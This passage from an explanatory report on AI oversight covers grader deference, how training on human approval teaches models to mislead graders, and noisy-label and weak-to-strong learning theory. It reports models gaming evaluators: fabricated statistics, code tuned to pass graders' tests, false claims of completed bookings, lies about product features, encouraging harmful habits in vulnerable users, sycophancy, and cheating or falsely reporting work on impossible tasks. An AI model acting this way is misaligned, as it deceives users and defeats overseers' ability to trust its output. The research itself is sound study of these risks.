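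Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that part of the gain arose because people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The researchers found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model, with averages of 3.61 and 5.80.

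Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, and so scores 65%. A model gets 75% right, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 30 + (0.75 × 70) = 82.5%. They beat both the model and their own unaided score without evaluating any of the model's reasoning. But if the model improves to 95%, the person scores 96.5% the same way, and the gain over the model shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.5.

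The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even among people who examine the model's claims carefully. The strategy also cannot explain the gains on Bowman and colleagues' other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants had little prior knowledge to use in that task, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its success.

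Newer models leave less room for the strategy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. The majority human answer was right and the model's was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two could have raised accuracy above the model's by at most 8.9 percentage points.

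### Why a deferring grader cannot correct the model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a grader who sees a persuasive explanation with an answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Suppose a model writes 400 answers, 300 correct and 100 wrong. One grader defers every time, and another makes random errors on 25% of answers.

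| | Deferring grader | Grader with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 300 of 300 | 225 of 300 |
| Wrong answers approved | 100 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Accurate verdicts | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Approved answers that are correct | 75% | 90% |

Both graders are 75% accurate. The deferring grader approves every answer and is therefore wrong on exactly the 100 answers that the model got wrong. This grader has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%. Because these rates add up to 100%, the grader's labels contain no information about which answers are correct, even though 75% of the labels are accurate.

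Fine-tuning the model on the answers this grader approved trains it on all of its own answers, with the same proportion of mistakes. Reinforcement learning won't help either, because every answer earns the same reward. If the grader instead compares two answers and picks whichever matches the model's usual view, training will strengthen that view whether or not it is true. The grader with random errors is no more accurate, but the answers it approves contain far fewer mistakes than the model's original output.

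Real graders know some things, so their labels can correct some errors. Suppose a model answers 400 questions and gets 100 wrong. A grader can judge 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model errs equally often on both groups, the grader will catch 20 of the 100 errors, and 80% of the grader's verdicts will be correct. If training then fixes those 20 errors and changes nothing else, the grader's verdicts on the new answers will still be 80% accurate, but the grader won't catch any of the 80 remaining errors.

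The accuracy of a grader who always defers to the model also rises automatically as the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time, the grader will be 95% accurate and still catch none of its errors. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with simply accepting the model's answer every time.

### Experts, better methods and newer models

Most participants in the main experiment were laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among experts, who can more easily recognise a mistake. They also tested only simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, so their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

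Even experts can be tempted to take shortcuts, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers who oversee coding agents sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its unit tests, or that an agent's plan reliably shows what it will do. Practice has limits too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, found that raters' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained experience. But on sentences where the AI fact-checker was unsure, these more practised raters were less accurate when they saw its evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help.

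Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, and current models make different and generally fewer mistakes. But people still follow wrong suggestions from a newer model. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These participants were also laypeople, so it remains uncertain how often experts defer to a current model on questions at the edge of their own knowledge.

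## How training on human approval can teach a model to mislead its graders

Even if graders never change, training on their approval can quickly shift a model's output towards the mistakes they miss.

### How selection raises the false positive rate

Suppose 20% of a model's wrong answers are persuasive, and a grader approves 80% of the persuasive ones. The rest are plain, and the grader approves 20% of those. The false positive rate is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 32%. Persuasive answers make up a fifth of the wrong answers but receive half of the mistaken approvals. If a developer trains the model to produce each kind of wrong answer in proportion to the approval it received, half of the new wrong answers will be persuasive, and the same grader's false positive rate will rise to 50%.

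| | Persuasive share of wrong answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 32% |
| After one round | 50% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 68% |
| After three rounds | 94% | 76% |

The grader approves persuasive wrong answers four times as often as plain ones, so each round of training quadruples the odds that a wrong answer is persuasive. The false positive rate climbs towards 80%, the rate at which the grader approves persuasive wrong answers. If the grader's errors were random, the false positive rate would stay at 32%.

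The effect on accuracy depends on how many correct answers are also persuasive. If 20% are, correct and wrong answers earn approval equally often, so accuracy stays the same while overall approval rises from 32% to 68% in two rounds. A developer who tracked only approval would conclude that the model had improved.

Now suppose 40% of correct answers are persuasive and the model starts out right half the time. Selection raises its accuracy to 58% after one round and 64% after two, but can't raise it above 67%, because only 67% of the original persuasive answers were correct. The mistakes that remain become more convincing with each round.

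Real training can also produce new kinds of answer, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The example assumes that a style approved on one question spreads to others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that this was true of an AI judge's preference for long answers but mostly not of its mistakes about individual answers.

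The rise in the false positive rate is easiest to measure when the judge is a fixed language model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school-level maths problems against such judges, which saw each solution but not the reference answer. The false positive rate rose in all twelve pairings of model and judge. It went from 45% to 99% with one of the weaker judges and from 16% to 47% with the strongest.

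Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing, and in one it fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was probably due to the judges. The smaller model still made no detectable gain.

The strongest judge accepted a wrong solution that had the correct number of pictures for each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. Only the last step was wrong, so a quick reader could easily have accepted it too.

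### The experiment with human graders

Wen and colleagues tested whether training would have the same effect on people. They used two models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two options and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks.

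They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for QuALITY, trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments from an earlier study;
- a general reward model for QuALITY, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests;
- an automatic reward for APPS, which a program earned by passing the two easiest unit tests.

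The APPS reward, which was meant to imitate graders' simple tests, correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five people graded the reading answers with a three-minute limit, and ten graded the programs with a ten-minute limit. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own inputs. They judged outputs from both the original and the trained model on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced each output. No grader saw the same question twice.

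| Training reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so their rise cannot come from the trained model failing on different questions. Overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved.

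With the task-specific reward, about half of the model's answers were wrong, so a 24-point increase in the false positive rate should have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only half as much, which suggests that graders also became less likely to approve correct answers.

Lack of effort does not explain these results. Graders of reading answers used the full three minutes for both models. Graders of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% of graders with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten graders and the p-value was 0.049.

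Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels and had people grade their output on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, this training rewarded only the right choice, not the argument for it, so the explanations were often unconvincing and graders tended to say they were unsure. In programming, graders became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. Flaws in the reward therefore seem to cause most of the damage, since the same training method did much less harm with an accurate reward.

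### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both reading models made up evidence, but graders found the trained model's more believable. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics on the benefits to national economies. The grader agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The original model sometimes gave nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and it could start by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently for the option it had chosen.

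In programming, the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the grader tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clearly organised, so the grader could easily find the error. The trained model's faulty programs generally had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Graders who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and training had taught the model to pass tests of that kind.

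Some of these changes would normally count as improvements. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its programs were less likely to contain the obvious errors that graders looked for first. Training had removed mistakes that were easy to notice, but it had not made the answers right.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model, possibly because that model had no internal signal marking its programs as faulty.

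### The dispute over the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, when training the reading model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 87% did not.

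The reward model received the question, the two options, and the reading model's answer and argument, but not the story. The list of training inputs that Wen and colleagues published is consistent with this. Without the story, the reward model could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Because the reading model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, better arguments were the main way to earn more reward.

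Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Because Llama 2 cannot process such long inputs, they had to replace it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the reward rose with it.

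To test how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as in the original experiment, but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the older model or its instructions contributed to the original decline. They did not test those two changes separately.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the task descriptions were too long, so their endings were cut off. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

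Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models. They argued that people with little time cannot check every claim against a long article, and that earlier studies had also withheld the passage from judges. They said they had not instructed the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They also said that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies may be unable to afford training on long texts. Chandna and colleagues objected that judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the missing stories.

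The reply is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that cannot check the answer, since the experiment was meant to imitate that situation. It is less convincing on why the model was trained on stories it mostly couldn't read. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to supply the necessary text, and the rerun suggests a model can make good use of it. The original result is therefore better evidence that training on a flawed reward can produce misleading answers than that ordinary RLHF usually produces them.

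The rerun does not test the human results, however, because nobody graded the new model's answers. The model is still wrong about 30% of the time, down from about 50% before training, and its mistakes could be more convincing than before. If graders approved wrong answers at the rates in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would fall only slightly, from about 23% before training (50% × 46.7%) to about 21% after (30% × 70.2%). The model would make fewer mistakes, but graders would be much more likely to miss each one.

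Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model either, although that model lacked the same information. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strong that incentive is in normal training.

### When the model can find the answer and the judge can't

A very capable model may be able to produce the right answer to a question its graders can't settle. It could then earn approval by being right, which the reading model in the disputed experiment usually couldn't do. But training favours correct answers only if they earn more approval than persuasive wrong ones. If graders can't tell the two apart, the reward favours whichever is easier to make convincing. That may well be the correct answer, but a false one has an advantage if the truth is complicated or disappointing.

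The effect can occur even when nobody withholds information from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult maths problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge saw the whole problem and the model's written solution, and could solve about 67% of such problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The first model's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative.

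The model had evidently learned some maths before it learned to exploit the judge. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Less than a third of the way through training, it was also impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions. A human grader would presumably notice the impersonation, but a confident tone or a plausible shortcut might well persuade them.

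The problem appeared sooner when the judge compared two solutions at a time, as graders usually do in RLHF. A much weaker version of the judge was also easier to exploit. Both findings concern AI judges, but they show that the effect can occur without missing text.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to studying a model with information its judge lacks. They trained a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features and prices. The customer, played by a large language model, could not see the features and had to ask about them. It chose whether to buy and compared conversations before learning whether the product was suitable. As training on these preferences continued, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

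Then 200 people each used one of two trained chatbots. One had learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase, so false promises did less to raise its ratings.

| What the researchers measured | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
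| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On the value scale, a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one chatbot was misleading them.

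This is the clearest evidence that a model with access to the truth can learn to misreport it in ways that can fool real people. But the chatbot had more information than the customer only because the researchers had given it a table. A customer who saw the same table could have checked the chatbot's claims in seconds, whereas a grader might not be able to check an advanced proof even with every page available. The researchers also simulated the training feedback, and they didn't test the chatbot with people before training it, so the test with people can't establish how much worse training made it.

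*RLHS* rewarded satisfaction, which depended partly on useful information. A reward for changing somebody's mind lacks even that connection to the truth. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports training models solely to shift a simulated listener's beliefs. When the listeners were stubborn and the cases came from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This is an extreme case, because real graders usually have some ability to recognise false claims, but it suggests that training may favour fabrication as graders lose that ability.

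None of these experiments trained a model on real people's judgments of questions that the model could demonstrably answer but the people could not. Kenton and colleagues used a judge with too little ability, Liang and colleagues used one with too little information, and both used language models to provide the training feedback. The experiments therefore leave uncertain how much people's knowledge and scepticism would slow a model in learning to mislead them.

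### Training on users' feedback

Developers can also train models on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give during ordinary conversations. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, but users may have a personal stake in the answer. A model can also learn about a user from the conversation, whereas it generally has no information about a paid grader.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users. They started with a model that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

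In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking. As with the shopping chatbot, the model had relevant information that its rater lacked.

Harmful behaviour also emerged when as few as 2% of simulated users rewarded it. In therapy-like conversations, these vulnerable users approved of answers that encouraged harmful habits such as drug use, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from their background information and encourage their habits, while behaving normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's,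 so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the harmful behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but began discouraging users from booking. Williams and colleagues suggest that this subtler behaviour would be harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

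The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including those who rewarded harmful advice, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would reward it, only what a model may learn if some do. Williams and colleagues also argue that paid graders are harder to exploit. A model that doesn't know who will judge it can't tailor an answer to one person's weaknesses, so it can only learn tricks that work on graders in general, perhaps including a confident or fluent style.

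In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers.

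Before release, OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the update's results on other automatic evaluations were generally good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it. User trials of this kind draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a weakness with the new training reward and were poorly suited to reveal it.

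OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This incident confirms that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it is unclear how much user ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes. The company also didn't report whether users accepted more false claims. The sycophancy was obvious enough for the company to recognise the problem within days, but a gradual loss of accuracy in answers that users couldn't check might have taken much longer to notice.

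### Why the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch

Training may make mistakes harder to catch even when it makes a model more accurate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so any errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but training optimises an AI system for approval much more directly.

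Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 30 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. A grader catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so it approves 12 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 30%. Suppose training then corrects every error the grader caught and no others. Three obvious errors and nine subtle ones remain. The model's accuracy has risen from 60% to 88%, but the same grader would now approve about 70% of its wrong answers.

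This is still a good outcome overall, because the expected number of wrong answers that the grader approves falls from 12 to about 8. But if training made the errors the grader caught subtle instead of correcting them, there would be 37 subtle errors and three obvious ones, and the grader would approve about 34 wrong answers. The false positive rate rises in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it alone whether training has corrected a model's mistakes or disguised them, and would also need to know how the model's accuracy had changed.

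Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a few hidden errors could be serious in safety research. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose a mistake. But a mistaken conclusion that a powerful AI system is safe could lead developers to deploy it before anyone finds the error. Reviewers may also have to assess a large volume of AI-written research quickly, and some errors may be unlike any that human researchers make.

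The paper presents an argument, without an experiment to measure how often reviewers miss such errors. It cites evidence that models misbehave when they cannot do what is asked. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the work in 29% of samples. A model that could correct its errors on an easier task may be able to earn approval on an impossible one only by disguising its failure, much like the reading model with the shortened stories. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The 45% and 29% figures count only misbehavior that evaluators detected, so they don't show how often subtler failures get past a reviewer.

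## What a strong student can learn from nearly random labels

If graders' mistakes were purely random, a developer could train an accurate model on labels barely more accurate than coin flips, given enough of them. Human graders may not meet the conditions this result depends on.

### Why random flips cost labels but not accuracy

Suppose symmetric noise flips each label with probability η = 45%. Correct answers are then labeled "correct" 55% of the time, and wrong answers are labeled "correct" 45% of the time. Every item is still more likely to get its true label than the wrong one, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels.

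This remains true when the features a model sees leave some doubt. Let q be the probability that an answer with certain features is correct. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give the probability that its noisy label is "correct":

noisy probability = (1 − 2η) × q + η

Subtracting one half from each side gives:

noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2η) × (q − ½)

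The factor 1 − 2η is positive whenever η is below one half, so noise moves the probability of a "correct" label towards 50% but never past it. With η at 45%, an answer that is 90% likely to be correct has a 54% chance of being labelled "correct", so its margin above 50% falls from 40 percentage points to 4.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. If n independent graders vote on one answer and each is wrong with probability η, right votes outnumber wrong ones by n(1 − 2η) on average, while chance shifts that margin by about √n. The ratio of the two is √n × (1 − 2η), so keeping it fixed as η approaches 1/2 requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2η)².

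| Accuracy of each vote | 1 − 2η | Votes needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.1 | about 270 |
| 51% | 0.02 | about 6,800 |

Going from 55% to 51% accuracy cuts the graders' edge over chance to a fifth, so it multiplies the number of votes by 25.

### Why the student needs no repeated votes

A student doesn't need 6,800 verdicts on every answer, which nobody could collect, because it is learning a rule that applies to many answers. Suppose a model already has an internal feature that perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones, and only has to learn which side is correct. Every label then gives evidence about which side that is, whichever answer it belongs to. At 55% accuracy, 270 labels on 270 different answers are enough to identify the correct side with 95% confidence, and the model can then classify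 any number of new answers.

Usually there are more than two possibilities. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that has to choose among N candidate rules, one of which is true. They proved that it can simply pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a share η of them, because only the noise contradicts it. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of items disagrees with η + ε(1 − 2η). If η is 45% and ε is 10%, these shares are 45% and 46%, so the learner needs enough labels to detect a difference of one percentage point. Their proof implies that this many will do:

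labels = 2 / (ε(1 − 2η))² × ln(2N/δ)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of learning a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of items. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the learner needs about 212,000 labels at 55% accuracy and 5.3 million at 51%. With perfect labels, about 100 would be enough. The number of candidates matters much less than the noise. With a million rules instead of 1,000, the number of labels needed at 55% accuracy rises only to about 350,000.

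The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance. Angluin and Laird showed that it can estimate any rate below one half from how often its best-fitting hypothesis disagrees with the labels.

Fewer labels than this may be enough. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a requirement that grows only as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but it still grows with the inverse square of the labels' margin over chance. Human grading could therefore take prohibitively long. At ten minutes per program, the limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment, 212,000 labels would take about 35,000 hours.

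### Whether ordinary training can find the rule

Even with enough labels, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule. Practical training instead minimises a loss, a penalty that depends on how far each prediction is from its label.

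Some common losses work badly with noisy labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues discuss Long and Servedio's proof of this for a standard family of losses and linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. On some datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, any amount of symmetric noise can reduce the trained classifier to random guessing. These losses penalise confident mistakes much more than they reward confident correct answers, so a few flipped labels can distort the whole fit.

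van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids this problem. If the classifier gives an item the score v, the loss is 1 − v when the label is positive and 1 + v when it is negative. The two always add up to 2, so random flips shrink the differences between classifiers' average losses by 1 − 2η but leave their order unchanged. They also showed that strong regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, makes most standard linear methods robust. A more flexible model can recover the right classifier with ordinary losses too, but it needs more labels.

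Developers may not need special methods. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that training as if the labels were accurate is nearly the best possible strategy in the worst case. Under symmetric noise, where each label is flipped with probability η, their bound on the extra error from n labels is proportional to 1/((1 − 2η)√n). The number of labels needed to keep that bound fixed therefore again grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

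### When a model supplies the labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model gives the same item the same label every time, so its mistakes are not random and asking it again adds nothing. A student can still correct a mistake by pooling similar items. If most items similar to a mislabelled one have the right label, a student that treats similar items alike cannot copy the mistake without getting many of the others wrong.

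Which items count as neighbours depends on the student. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can copy this rule exactly, but one that starts from a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences did better than the rule.

The theory assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half the items in each true class. The swayed grader meets that condition, since it mislabels 45% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. But if the student groups answers by style, a persuasive wrong answer will have many neighbours with the same wrong label.

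### A teacher near chance and an accurate student

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can approach perfect accuracy even as its teacher's accuracy approaches 50%. Both models are linear classifiers with normally distributed features. In each model, a small set of features varies widely from item to item, while a huge number of others vary less. The true label depends on the sign of a single feature, which belongs to the widely varying set in both models but stands out more in the student.

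Training has three steps:

1. The teacher learns from n correct labels. It has far more features than examples, so many combinations of weights fit the labels perfectly, and it takes the one with the smallest weights. Much of that fit relies on irrelevant features, so its accuracy on new items is close to chance.
2. The teacher labels a larger set of m new items, where m = n^u and u is greater than 1.
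3. The student fits all m labels exactly, including the mistakes, by the same smallest-weights method. It never sees a correct label.

The student's success depends on the number of weak labels and on the structure of both models' features. Say the student has n^p features, of which n^r are favoured, and the favoured ones account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. Write p′, q′ and r′ for the same quantities in the teacher. As n grows, the student's error approaches zero if

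u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and approaches one half if u is below that threshold. The theorem also has these conditions:

- the true label depends on one favoured feature, as described above;
- every feature of the teacher is also a feature of the student, and either both models favour it or neither does, so the student can represent the teacher exactly;
- q + r > u and q′ + r′ > 1, which keeps the favoured features fairly faint;
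- u < (p + 1 + q + r − q′ − r′)/2, so there are not too many weak labels.

For the teacher itself to approach chance, p′ + 1 must also be less than 2(q′ + r′).

One of the settings that Wu and Sahai plot shows both outcomes. With p = 3, q = 0.9 and r = 0.8 for the student, and p′ = 1.4, q′ = 0.9 and r′ = 0.4 for the teacher, the threshold is u = 1.1. If n is 1,000, the teacher has about 16,000 features, and a favoured one has about twice the variance of an unfavoured one. The student has a billion features, and its favoured ones have about 8,000 times the variance of the rest. The threshold corresponds to about 2,000 weak labels, although the theorem describes a limit and gives no exact cutoff at this size.

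For some other feature structures, no number of labels within the theorem's range is enough. A student with the same features as its teacher gains nothing, so a model cannot improve by training on its own labels in this setting. But in some cases the student would fail with the original n correct labels and succeed with the larger set of nearly random ones.

Wu and Sahai ran simulations with n = 50. In settings where the theory predicts success, the student's accuracy rose as the teacher labelled more items, but the rise was gradual instead of a jump from chance to perfection. A student trained on the same number of correct labels did better in every case. The jump also requires the truth to line up with a single favoured feature. Wu and Sahai expect real models to move between intermediate levels of accuracy, which would mean a PGR below 1.

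### Whether the teacher's mistakes must be spread out

Wu and Sahai deliberately ruled out independent noise. Their teacher is a fixed rule that the student could in principle copy, mistakes included. The student's success depends on how much of the true feature remains in its output (survival) and how much else the output contains (contamination).

student's accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan(survival / contamination)

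The student is right about 53% of the time if the ratio is 0.1, 75% if it is 1, and 97% if it is 10.

The teacher keeps a faint trace of the true feature. For the student to recover it, the teacher's edge over chance must exceed roughly 1/√m, since random guesses could match m labels that well by luck. This is the same calculation as for voting, with the votes spread over m items. The student fits the labels with the smallest possible weights, so it relies mainly on features that vary widely. Almost all of the teacher's remaining weight is on other features, so the student amplifies the trace of the true feature and dampens most of the teacher's mistakes.

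The teacher's mistakes come from thousands of features, but the theorem doesn't depend directly on that spread. The student treats all unfavoured features alike, so the proof can combine all the teacher's weight on them into a single direction. Mistakes that all came from one unfavoured feature would therefore do no more harm. The proof does require the teacher to put much less weight on the other favoured features than on the true one. Spreading the mistakes helps meet this condition because little of the weight then falls on any feature the student favours. A teacher whose mistakes followed one prominent feature, such as a confident tone, could violate the condition if the student favoured that feature.

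Wu and Sahai expect a third outcome, which they call weak imitation, if the student moderately favours the direction behind the teacher's mistakes. With enough labels, the student would learn to copy the teacher. They have not proved this. If they are right, collecting more labels could eventually make the student worse, which never happens with independent votes.

Other theoretical work supports the idea that where the mistakes fall matters more than their total size. In an example by Li and Cai, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends Wu and Sahai's analysis to a more general condition, based on how the two models' representations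 overlap. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) found that a student can filter out errors spread over its less prominent features, but that gaps in the teacher's features limit what the student can learn.

Other models of learning give less impressive results. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed networks that predict a number. The student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01, but a teacher at 0.9 could not produce one below 0.81. This doesn't contradict Wu and Sahai, because a classifier only needs the right sign, which a prediction can have even when it is far too small.

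In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the student has to stop training early, before it learns the teacher's mistakes. If it trains indefinitely, it ends up copying the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar danger in a nonlinear network with plenty of data. The student corrected wrong labels early on but could get worse with further training.

### Where human grading may break the assumptions

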